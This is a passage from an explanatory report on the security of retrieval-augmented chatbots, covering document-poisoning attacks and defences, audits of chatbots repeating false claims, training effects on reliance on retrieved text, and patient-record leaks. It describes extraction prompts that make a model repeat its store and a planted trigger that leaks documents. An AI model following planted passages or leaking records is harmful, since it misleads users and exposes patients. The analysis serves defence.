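If the planted text reaches the prompt 80% of the time and the model then follows it 60% of the time, the attack succeeds on 48% of attempts. The two conditions can conflict, because text tuned to match a question closely may read oddly, which makes it easier for a filter to catch. Tran and colleagues list this conflict as an open problem for attackers, along with the inside knowledge of the retriever or generator that many attacks need.

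Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 135 studies published up to April 2026 and found that the passages attackers plant are becoming less odd. Recent ones are fluent and fit in with the documents around them. The attacks in 31 of the 64 attack studies also have no fixed target. Some try to affect any future question about a topic, while others try to extract unknown documents from the store.

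The best-known figure in the survey comes from an attack called PoisonedRAG, which succeeded on 97% of targeted questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The attacker knew each question in advance and planted five passages for it. In a system that retrieves five passages, these could take every slot and leave no accurate text to contradict them. The result shows that a model will usually repeat a falsehood when every document supports it and the model is told to answer from the documents. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when one bad page appears among several good ones, which is more likely in a hospital's files.

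Success rates may differ between studies because of differences in budget, access to the system or the definition of success. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against ranking attacks or defences by their headline numbers. They add that only a few defences have been tested against an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

### Weighing sources and counting agreement

One group of defences gives more weight to trustworthy sources. Suppose a page from a national health service has a weight of 0.9 and two pages from unknown websites have 0.3 each. If the two websites agree on an answer that contradicts the health service, a simple count favours them by two to one, but a weighted count favours the health service by 0.9 to 0.6. A system can base the weights on a source's reputation or its agreement with other sources, and can apply them when ranking passages or combining answers.

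This works only if the system correctly identifies the source. In 2025 some chatbots confused established publications with Russian propaganda sites made to look like them, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*. A trusted source can also contain errors, like the conversion mistake in the Hokkaido hospital's own files, or someone may alter one of its pages.

Another approach is to look for agreement across passages. RobustRAG, one of the methods in the survey by Xu and colleagues, has the model read each passage separately, then combines the answers in a way that limits any one passage's influence. The simplest version is a vote. Suppose ten passages give six votes for the true answer, two for a false one and two for neither. An attacker who replaces one passage can take at most one vote from the true answer and add one to the false answer, leaving a vote of five to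 three. In general, the true answer still wins after an attacker replaces t passages if its original lead was greater than 2t.

This kind of guarantee holds however the planted text is worded, as long as the number of planted passages stays within the limit. Certified accuracy is the share of questions whose answers are both correct and protected by the guarantee. RobustRAG's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA was 69 to 71% for multiple-choice questions and 31 to 38% when the model had to write its own answer. These are minimum values, so accuracy under an actual attack may be higher.

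The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker controls more passages than the limit allows. Voting also assumes that the other passages are independent and mostly right. If a hospital updates a telephone extension on one page and leaves the old number on four others, voting favors the old number. Reading passages separately works poorly for questions whose answers combine facts from several documents.

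In Dai and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, RobustRAG raised accuracy on the poisoned HotpotQA questions from 44.4% to 64.0% but lowered it on RealtimeQA, where the passages were correct, from 72.5% to 65.8%. With Qwen 72B, it raised both scores by 3 to 4 points. TrustRAG, which looks for clusters of suspicious passages, raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on RealtimeQA to 78.5% but lowered it on the poisoned questions to 40.0%, so a defence can evidently fail on data it was not tuned for.

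Other defences look for passages with unusual wording, or inspect the model's internal activity as it processes them. The first approach works less well when the planted text is fluent. Once someone notices an error, tracing tools can identify the passage most responsible so that an administrator can delete it. This limits later damage but doesn't help anyone who has already received a wrong answer.

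Checking documents before they enter the store is the least developed defence. Xu and colleagues counted 42 attacks that begin by planting content, but only 4 of 56 defences that act mainly at that point. For a private store, recording who added or changed each file seems the most practical measure, since it does not depend on spotting a lie from its wording. Operators of chatbots that search the open web have no comparable control over what people publish.

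### What audits of public chatbots found

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. Its 2025 report, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, found that the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while the share in which the chatbot gave no answer fell from 31% to 0%. NewsGuard says this happened because chatbots gained web search, stopped declining to answer and began to treat unreliable sites as credible.

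NewsGuard's monitor sorts responses into false claims, non-responses and debunks, so the share of debunks can be found by subtraction. It rose from 51% to 65% over the year. The share of false claims nearly doubled across all prompts, from 18% to 35%, but rose less among the prompts that chatbots answered, from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. Much of the increase in both false and correct responses came from chatbots answering prompts they would previously have declined.

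The results also vary considerably from month to month.

| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not stated | Not stated |

The July figures come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covers 11 chatbots rather than 10. A year-on-year comparison ending in July instead of August would have shown almost no increase in false claims. The combined rate of false claims and non-responses fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that quickly, so the choice of claims probably explains much of the change.

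NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots on 10 false claims. NewsGuard repeated the test in May with the same numbers of chatbots and claims, but the public summary of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no overall rate, so the available figures don't show whether the problem grew or shrank during 2026.

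NewsGuard's prompts are also harder than ordinary questions. Axios describes three types: neutral questions, questions that assume the false claim is true, and malicious prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. A combined rate therefore mixes results for curious readers with results for propagandists who want help writing. The rates also differed greatly between chatbots. In August 2025, Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims in 57% of responses and Perplexity's in 47%. The Decoder gives 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, and notes that Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier. The same web can affect all of these products, so the range suggests that a developer's choices make a large difference.

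The audits cannot show how much of the change came from search. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the companies released new models, connected them to the web and, according to Axios, made them respond to more prompts. Isolating the effect of search would require testing the same claims on the same model on the same day, with search on and off and the refusal policy unchanged. Because the developers had themselves relaxed the models' trained caution, the fall in non-responses is not evidence that retrieved text overrode it.

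NewsGuard also has a commercial interest because it sells data about unreliable websites and false claims. In June 2025 it offered employees of AI companies a version of its monthly audit that named the chatbots, according to its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). The company chooses the claims, writes the prompts and scores the answers, though its commercial interest doesn't make its counts wrong.

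The same May audit covered the Pravda network, a group of Russian sites that NewsGuard says exist to influence AI models. The chatbots repeated the network's claims or gave no answer 24% of the time. Of these audits, this one comes closest to testing poisoning outside the laboratory, but a chatbot that repeated a claim might have learned it in training, found it through search or accepted it from the prompt.

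A more recent test is more favourable to chatbots. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard's researchers to write 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

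The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 responses, or 7%. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15%. All six chatbots recognised the false premise about the monastery. A model that combines what it knows with several sources can apparently do better than a reader who sees only the links.

However, NPR used different standards for the two. A page of search results failed only if all its relevant links gave false information, while a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many responses counted as failures still contained useful context. The 7% is also not directly comparable with NewsGuard's 28%, because the claims, prompts and scoring differ.

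AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the links below them. Google's appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, whereas Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Adding a language model to a search engine does not by itself provide the protection that the chatbots did. Even a chatbot that challenges a story can misattribute it. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, a kind of deception that defeats systems that weight sources.

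Models' answers also seem to depend on what the web contains about a claim. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Published corrections may raise p by giving the retriever something accurate to find. They might also help by entering the training data, or fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to refute. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) received misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims, so a published correction doesn't guarantee an accurate answer.

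Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested chatbots on ordinary news rather than propaganda. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots, using stories the BBC had published that day in six regional services. A model cannot remember that day's news, so apart from lucky guesses, m is close to zero and the formula reduces to accuracy ≈ c × p. The audit therefore mostly measures whether the chatbot finds the right page and follows it.

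Among the best systems, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of questions correctly and Grok 4 answered 95.0%. Of the 1,497 wrong answers across all six chatbots, 38.8% occurred because the chatbot failed to find relevant content, and 32.7% because it relied on a related source with different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer.

Average accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, while the other five services averaged between 88.9% and 91.3%. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian, which the BBC's Hindi service had put at 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12% and answered 10%. The passage was wrong for the question as asked, though nobody had planted it, and the model lacked the knowledge to notice.

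The high scores also depend on easy conditions. BBC stories are prominent and well indexed, and accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 points when chatbots had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Some companies respect the BBC's restrictions on automated access, which puts their chatbots at a disadvantage in this test.

Over four days, the researchers also added one subtle falsehood, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person, to each question about the United States and Canada. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on these. Here the falsehood came from the user, and the retrieved pages could often have corrected it.

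The models often noticed the falsehood but still answered incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% and answered 46% correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but answered the most questions correctly, because its search often brought up the true facts anyway. A warning in a chatbot's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that its final answer is free of the falsehood.

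## How instruction tuning and RLHF change reliance on retrieved text

Two models given the same passage can differ widely in how often they follow it. Training causes part of this difference, so developers affect a model's context reliance (c in the accuracy formula) whether or not they intend to.

Three kinds of later training could raise or lower c: instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers; preference training, such as RLHF; and reinforcement learning on task rewards, where a program checks the final answer. Most of the evidence is about instruction tuning.

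### Context reliance during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning ought to raise c, because many instructions ask the model to work from a supplied text, for example to find the total price of a trip from its itinerary. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that it does so only at first. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on three public datasets and measured context reliance repeatedly during training. Their tests used altered biographies of 500 real people, 400 questions about invented world events, and instructions to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

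During tuning on a dataset called TULU, Llama 2's context reliance rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. On the invented world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before it began to fall. Average scores on standard benchmarks, including a reading test, kept rising long after the drop began, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed it. In this example, further tuning reversed most of the early gain, but the model still relied on context slightly more than it did before tuning.

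The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. The drop remained when they removed any overlap between the facts in the tuning data and the tests, and when they tuned only on examples that came with a context. Telling the model in the prompt to prioritize the context didn't prevent the drop either.

Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of example. In one, a sentence says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model has no prior knowledge of Emmy, so it has to rely on the sentence. In the other, the same sentence is about Einstein, and the model can answer from memory.

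Training lowers the loss, which for each example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If p starts at 0.05 for Emmy and 0.6 for Einstein, the losses are about 3.0 and 0.5, so examples like Emmy's dominate early training and push the model towards using the context. Once the model uses the context reliably, most of the remaining loss comes from examples like Einstein's. The model can reduce that loss by drawing more on memory, and its weight on the context falls. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer model. In Llama 7B they saw attention to the context rise and fall in the same way, though they do not claim that this caused the change in behaviour.

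Remedies based on this explanation gave limited gains. Goyal and colleagues added training examples with deliberately false contexts, but this helped only on tasks similar to the added examples. Updating only some of the weights that control attention improved results on certain tasks but could lower scores on standard benchmarks.

If examples like Einstein's cause the damage, the mix of tuning data matters. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, estimated that mix for three popular datasets. They measured a tuned model's attention to the user's text as it processed each example answer, and called an example context-dependent if the score exceeded 0.6. They found that 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT were context-dependent, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but context-dependent examples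 were a minority at every setting from 0.5 to 0.8, with shares from 4% to 34%.

The same researchers hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked eight open models to find it. Most of the tuned models did worse than their untuned versions, but mainly when the prompt contained the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-chat recovered 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. Tuning had evidently not removed the ability to read the context. The markers seem to make the model give less weight to what the user supplies, which could affect RAG systems that put their passages in the user's turn. The test contains no false statements, so it measures how well a model finds information, not whether it follows a passage that contradicts its memory.

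Tuning a model only on tasks that require a supplied text can make it worse at following instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that when Vicuna-7B, a model tuned on ShareGPT, was tuned this way, its answers became more faithful to the supplied text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers did not fully explain the fall, since it also appeared among answers of similar length.

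### Terse falsehoods and well-supported ones

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three small base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model a false statement about a fact, such as an athlete's sport, a country's official language or a company's headquarters, then had it complete a sentence about that fact. The context reliance rate is the share of prompts where the model gave the context's false answer.

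The falsehood came in two forms. The terse form was one sentence claiming, for example, that the capital of Russia is Tokyo. The coherent form added supposed evidence, such as that the Russian government's website lists Tokyo as the capital and that Tokyo is the seat of government.

| Model | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
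| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models followed the terse falsehoods 41 to 50 points less often than the base models did, but most of that resistance disappeared with the coherent passages. Instruction tuning would therefore give readers little protection against someone who plants a fluent page with a few invented details, at least in models of this size.

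The terse prompts may exaggerate the change. They consist of a false sentence followed by the beginning of the same sentence, and a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, would tend to repeat the ending. Tuning may weaken that tendency. Apart from their evidence, the coherent prompts also differ from the terse ones by repeating the false answer three to five times and ending with an explicit question. Sun and colleagues found that repetition alone increases reliance on a passage. Goyal and colleagues varied where the answer appeared in their invented passages, and reliance on those passages fell during tuning. The near-total reliance in the newer test may partly reflect how easy its passages are to copy from.

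Every statement in the test was false, so following these statements less often was always an improvement. But a brief statement can also be a true correction, such as a line in a staff bulletin naming a new director. Pandere and colleagues acknowledge that their tuned models might give too little weight to facts stated so briefly.

The other half of the study examines the models' attention heads, the components that control which earlier words influence the next one. Some heads push the output towards the answer in the context, others towards the answer in memory, and many do both. The researchers asked whether tuning creates a new set of heads to handle conflicts between the two (rewiring) or strengthens and weakens the existing ones (gating).

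The researchers ranked the heads by their effect on the choice between the two answers, then compared the top heads in each base model with those in its tuned version. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten that share nine heads have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. The average overlaps were 0.82 for Gemma, 0.74 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. The researchers had decided in advance to count a set as preserved if its overlap was at least 0.6, which Qwen only just reached. The connections between components overlapped less, at 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, so the case for pure gating is strongest for Llama.

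Ranking heads shows only that they are associated with the choice. To test whether they cause it, the researchers suppressed the five most important context heads in each model. Context reliance fell by 83 points in base Gemma, 41 in base Qwen and 31 in base Llama. Suppressing five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Reliance fell less in the tuned models, by 10 to 34 points, because they followed the terse statements less often to begin with.

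If tuning mostly adjusts existing components, the model still has the tendency to follow context, and something in the prompt can bring it out. The coherent passages did this, and removing the chat template had a similar effect in experiments by Wang and colleagues. Pandere and colleagues used no chat template at all, so it is unclear how their tuned models would behave in a chatbot. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because released chat models have usually gone through preference training as well.

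### Two rewards with opposite aims

Reinforcement learning can set context reliance deliberately. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, call a model trustworthy if it answers from the retrieved text and ignores its parametric knowledge. They took questions from Natural Questions, replaced the right answer in each passage with another name of the same type, and used this reward:

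- +a if the response contains the substituted answer and not the original one
- −a if it contains the original answer
- −b if it contains neither

Further terms penalised drifting far from the starting model and producing repetitive text. The researchers then tested the models on questions the models could answer correctly from memory, using passages in which the correct answer had been replaced. Llama-2-7B-chat gave the substituted answer to 46.0% of these questions before training and 94.9% afterwards. Among responses that gave either the original or the substituted answer, the share giving the original fell from 40% to 0.7%.

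The training carried over unevenly to other material. On two sets of multiple-choice questions with more convincing false passages, the base version of Llama 2 followed the passage about 10 points more often after training, while the chat version followed it 8 to 9 points less often. The figures for the chat model and Vicuna are identical on one of these sets, which may be a copying error. The chat model's score on school arithmetic problems also fell from 21.7% to 17.1%.

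The reward does not depend on whether a passage is true. A model that fully learned to maximize it would have c = 1 and be right only as often as its passages are.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) has the opposite aim. It presents a method called Knowledgeable-R1, which rewards only correct answers and gives the model extra chances to earn that reward by answering from memory. The model writes some answers from the question alone and others from the question with passages. The method then treats the answers written without passages as if the model had written them with the passages in the prompt, and compares both kinds in one pool.

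An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward in the pool, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a misleading passage leads to four wrong answers, while three of four answers from memory are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.375. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.3 and each wrong answer about −0.8. Without the answers from memory, all four rewards would be zero, so no answer would be better than the average and the model would learn nothing from the question.

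The method also multiplies the negative advantages of answers from memory by a factor between 0.01 and 1. On one dataset, this factor fell to 0.01 within eight steps, after which training barely penalized wrong answers from memory. This keeps the model willing to contradict a passage, but it also encourages the model to stick with a wrong answer from memory when the passage is right.

Half the training passages were right and half were wrong. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B on questions that take several steps of reasoning. "Ordinary reinforcement learning" means training that rewards correct answers written with the passages but doesn't add the memory answers.

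| Training and prompt | Right passages | Wrong passages |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, no passages | 27.7% | 25.9% |
| No extra training, with passages | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with passages | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1, with passages | 75.1% | 43.9% |

On questions the untrained model could answer from memory, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 89.6% correctly when given wrong passages, compared with 57.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its advantage was much smaller on simpler one-step questions (66.0% against 62.5%). Some of the gain did not come from ignoring wrong passages, because the training also raised the model's accuracy without any passages, to 36.7% on the questions in the right-hand column.

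When the passages were accurate, the method scored 2.5 points lower than ordinary reinforcement learning on the questions in the table, and 4.3 points lower with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers' claim that it loses nothing in this case is true only in comparison with the untrained model.

The share of wrong passages in training strongly affected the scores. When 1% were wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 17.3% on wrong passages and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 14.3%, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model. At 25% wrong, the two methods scored 29.3% and 20.0%. The researchers take the 3-point lead at 1% as a sign that the model learns to recognise unreliable passages, not merely how often passages are wrong, but so small a lead is weak evidence for that. The figures suggest instead that a model trained by reinforcement learning on mostly accurate sources will get little practice at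 resisting bad ones.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied why such practice matters in a setting simple enough to calculate the best choice exactly. They trained very small models on a text puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. Trying the key again is better after one failure, but the hammer is better after two. Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to make the better choice in both cases. It raised the probability of choosing the hammer after two failures from 56% to 77%, and lowered the probability of choosing it after one failure from 22% to 10%.

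When the original model almost never tried the hammer at the right moment, training usually made it try the hammer even less often. The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt makes the switch and succeeds. In the main experiments, a run had a 50% chance of learning the switch when the expected number of such groups was about 35.

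The arithmetic from the puzzle also applies to a model that nearly always follows its retrieved passages. If the model correctly contradicts a false passage once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts (1 − 0.999⁸) would contain a success and so be useful. Knowledgeable-R1 avoids this problem by supplying answers from the model's memory. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem in the opposite direction. After training, their 1.3-billion-parameter model gave the substituted answer only 24% of the time, which they attributed to too few attempts that used the passage.

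### Does preference training produce deference to documents?

Preference training can make a model agree with opinions its users state, a tendency known as sycophancy, perhaps because raters prefer to hear that they are right. It could also make a model agree with retrieved documents, if raters prefer answers that match the text without checking whether the text is true. But if raters know the facts and mark down answers that repeat a falsehood, training could make the model less likely to follow a false document.

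There is little direct evidence of how instruction tuning and RLHF change a model's reliance on retrieved text. A clean test would give the same true and false passages to one model just before and just after RLHF. The closest evidence in the studies above is a set of baseline scores from Zhang and colleagues, who tested three related models with altered passages before applying their own training. The models were Llama-2-7B, a base model; Vicuna-7B, a version of it tuned on ChatGPT conversations; and Llama-2-7B-chat, which has been through RLHF.

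| Model | Plain instruction | Passage presented as someone's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.0% | 62.2% |

The percentages show how often each model gave the substituted answer. The chat model followed the passage slightly less often than Vicuna when given a plain instruction, but 11 points more often when the prompt presented the passage as a person's opinion and asked for an answer on that basis. This would fit with RLHF having taught deference to people more than to documents, but the comparison can't establish it because the two tuned models learned from different data, and Vicuna imitated ChatGPT, which had gone through RLHF. The base model may have scored low only because it is bad at following instructions.

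Preference training can make a model defer to retrieved text when a developer designs it to. Context-DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that agrees with the context, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares it with other methods on questions whose passages contain altered facts. With Llama-3.1-8B, Context-DPO raised the share of answers that exactly matched the altered passage from 49.0% to 76.7% on one-step questions, and from 22.5% to 67.7% on questions with several altered facts. With Qwen3-8B, the shares barely changed, going from 64.2% to 63.9% and from 50.2% to 50.1%. Qwen's scores on the other tests hardly moved either, so the training may not have worked on that model. Because researchers deliberately trained for agreement with the context, these results don't show which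 preferences ordinary raters pass on to a chatbot.

None of these tests includes a harmful request. A model could follow false passages more often after RLHF and still refuse just as reliably, or the reverse.

### Letting the operator adjust context reliance

Prompting is the simplest way to change how much a model relies on its context, but Sun and colleagues found that telling models to use only the passage or only memory had a limited effect. Several other methods offer firmer control.

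Wang, Bai and colleagues added a special marker to every context-dependent instruction in the training data, so that an operator can later add it to a prompt when the answer should come from the supplied text. With Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT, the marker raised recall of a sentence hidden in the supplied text from 34% to 70%, but lowered the quality of ordinary conversation from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. With WizardLM, which has more context-dependent examples, recall rose from 74% to 93% and conversation quality from 5.8 to 6.2. The researchers suspect that when such examples are few and unusual, the model also learns to associate the marker with their style.

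Knowledgeable-R1 lets developers adjust how much a model relies on retrieved passages, but only at training time. On questions with several altered facts, doubling the weight on answers written with passages raised accuracy from 75.5% to 78.0% when the passages were right and lowered it from 37.3% to 32.7% when they were wrong. Changing this reliance again requires retraining the model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, built a dial that works while the model is answering. They trained one small model to follow the context and another to follow its memory. At each step, all three models score the possible next words, and the system chooses from

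softmax[ L + α(P − N) ]

where L is the large model's scores, P and N are those of the context-following and memory-following models, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The operator sets α.

Suppose the large model scores the remembered answer 5 and the passage's answer 3. If these are the only options, it picks the passage's answer with probability 12%. The difference between the small models' scores, P − N, is +3 for the passage's answer and −3 for the remembered one. With α at 0.5, the passage's answer totals 4.5 and the remembered answer 3.5, so the probability of picking the passage's answer rises to 73%. A negative α would lower that probability.

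The researchers tested the dial on models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, using a score out of 100 that gives more credit for following the passage in harder conflicts. On questions from MuSiQue, the dial raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 42.6 to 89.3 and Llama-3-70B's from 38.1 to 66.7. Prompting the models to follow the context raised their scores to only 52 to 53. An older method, context-aware decoding, amplifies the difference between a model's predictions with and without the passage. It raised Qwen's score to 67.7 but slightly lowered Llama's. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* also found that context-aware decoding made Llama-3.1-8B follow altered passages less often.

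The adjustment requires running two extra models that share the large model's vocabulary. It also requires the large model's word scores, which many commercial services do not provide in full. A high test score shows only that the model follows the retrieved text, whether or not the text is accurate. When test passages contained the wrong kind of answer, such as a city where the answer should be a person, Qwen chose that answer 24% of the time before the adjustment and 85% afterwards.

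A system could instead detect conflicts and treat them separately. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* trains a small classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, when a statement contradicts what the model learned in training. The classifier can't determine which side is right. The system built around it always strengthens the passage's influence on the answer, which works on a benchmark that counts the passage's answer as correct.

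An operator therefore has to choose the setting based on what they already know about the store, for example high for a hospital's telephone extensions and lower for well-known drug doses. Even then, the setting applies to every passage in the prompt, so a high value chosen for the official manual also makes the model rely more on an outdated copy retrieved with it.

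## Private information in the documents and in the model

The Hokkaido assistant's developers plan to let it read patient records. Once a hospital assistant can do this, private information can leak at several points. The example below follows the record of an invented patient who has HIV.

### Where a patient record can leak

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and sorted leaks by whether they begin in the original files, the index, the retrieved passages, the answer or the user's question.

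The record can leak from the original files before anyone asks the assistant a question. Someone may leave a copy on an unprotected shared drive, or the hospital may let every employee open every folder. Staff also put names into documents without knowing that the assistant will later index them.

The index holds another copy of each passage's text and, for a dense retriever, a list of numbers called an embedding that represents the passage. An attacker who obtains an embedding can sometimes reconstruct part of the text. Bodea and colleagues found few proposals for protecting embeddings and none for protecting the corresponding text.

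When a question matches a patient's record, the retriever copies passages from the record into the prompt. The generator can use anything in those passages, including details that aren't needed to answer the question. A nurse who asks which dressing the patient needs may retrieve a passage that also mentions HIV. If an outside company runs the generator, the passage also leaves the hospital.

The answer can repeat such details, and the system may keep the answer in a conversation history, a cache or a log. The question can be just as sensitive, for example when a doctor includes a patient's name and symptoms. If a search agent also uses the open web, it can send those details to an outside search engine in its search terms.

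When a system retrieves a health record, a log that keeps questions, passages and answers becomes another copy, often with different permissions from the original. Deleting the record from the store does not delete it from the log. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data extra protection and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Where that right applies, an operator has to find the index entries and logs as well as the file.

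### Accidental disclosure

Many leaks happen without an attacker. Suppose a hospital porter reasonably asks the assistant why a certain patient has a room alone, and the assistant answers from the patient's record, which the porter could not have opened directly. This can happen when the search runs with the system's permissions instead of the user's. The indexing software has to read every file, so unless another program checks the user's rights, anyone who can ask a question can get answers from every file.

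Security researchers call such a system a confused deputy, meaning a program with broad permissions that acts for someone with narrower ones. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by RoyChowdhury and colleagues in which Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, chats and files, exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted. This can happen when an index or cache still holds a file's content after the file is deleted.

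Checking permissions doesn't help if the permissions are too broad. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts quoted in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) warn that this can be far too much. For example, a list of planned layoffs might sit for years in a folder that the whole company can open. Employees are unlikely to find it by browsing, but an assistant can retrieve it when someone asks an ordinary question about next year's staffing.

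### Extracting documents from the store

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, showed that an outsider who can only send messages to a system can copy text out of its document store. One part of each message resembles the text the attacker wants, so that the retriever finds that text. The other part gets the generator to repeat the text it receives.

The researchers tested this on a store of 200,000 dialogues between doctors and patients and a store of 500,000 emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The retriever returned two passages for each message. In untargeted attacks, which try to copy as much as possible, the part of the message meant for the retriever was random web text. In targeted attacks, this part named a disease or resembled the words that usually come before a phone number or email address. The table shows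 how many of 250 messages made the model copy at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the store.

| Store | Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 107 | 118 |
| Medical dialogues | Llama-2-13B-chat | 96 | 54 |
| Medical dialogues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 115 | 183 |
| Enron emails | Llama-2-7B-chat | 54 | 46 |
| Enron emails | Llama-2-13B-chat | 95 | 117 |
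| Enron emails | GPT-3.5-turbo | 116 | 129 |

All three models had gone through safety training. GPT-3.5-turbo copied text most often in all four tests. A request to repeat supplied text is usually harmless, so a model that follows instructions well may be easier to exploit this way. Model size alone doesn't explain the results, since the larger Llama copied less from the medical dialogues than the smaller one did.

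Retrieving up to four passages per message did not increase the leak much, because the models tended to copy part of only one passage.

Later attacks recover more of the store and look more like ordinary use. Tran and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Jiang and colleagues in which an agent uses each leaked passage to decide what to ask next and can gradually explore a store it knew nothing about at the start. Another attack, IKEA, collects information through harmless-looking questions about related concepts, so a filter for requests to repeat the context would probably miss it. An attacker who can tamper with the generator's fine-tuning can extract documents more directly by planting a hidden trigger. The trigger planted by Peng and colleagues made a model leak retrieved documents in up to 94% of attempts.

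These results are hard to compare because, as Xu and colleagues point out, some studies count exact copies while others count personal details. They recommend reporting the share of the store that an attack recovers and the number of questions it needs. Even a small share can be serious. An attacker who copies 100 dialogues from a store of 200,000 has taken only 0.05% of it, but has exposed up to 100 patients. Most defences are designed for an attacker who wants a particular record, and only two of the 56 defence studies in the survey cover an attacker who will take whatever the store contains.

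### Stealing data through another person's assistant

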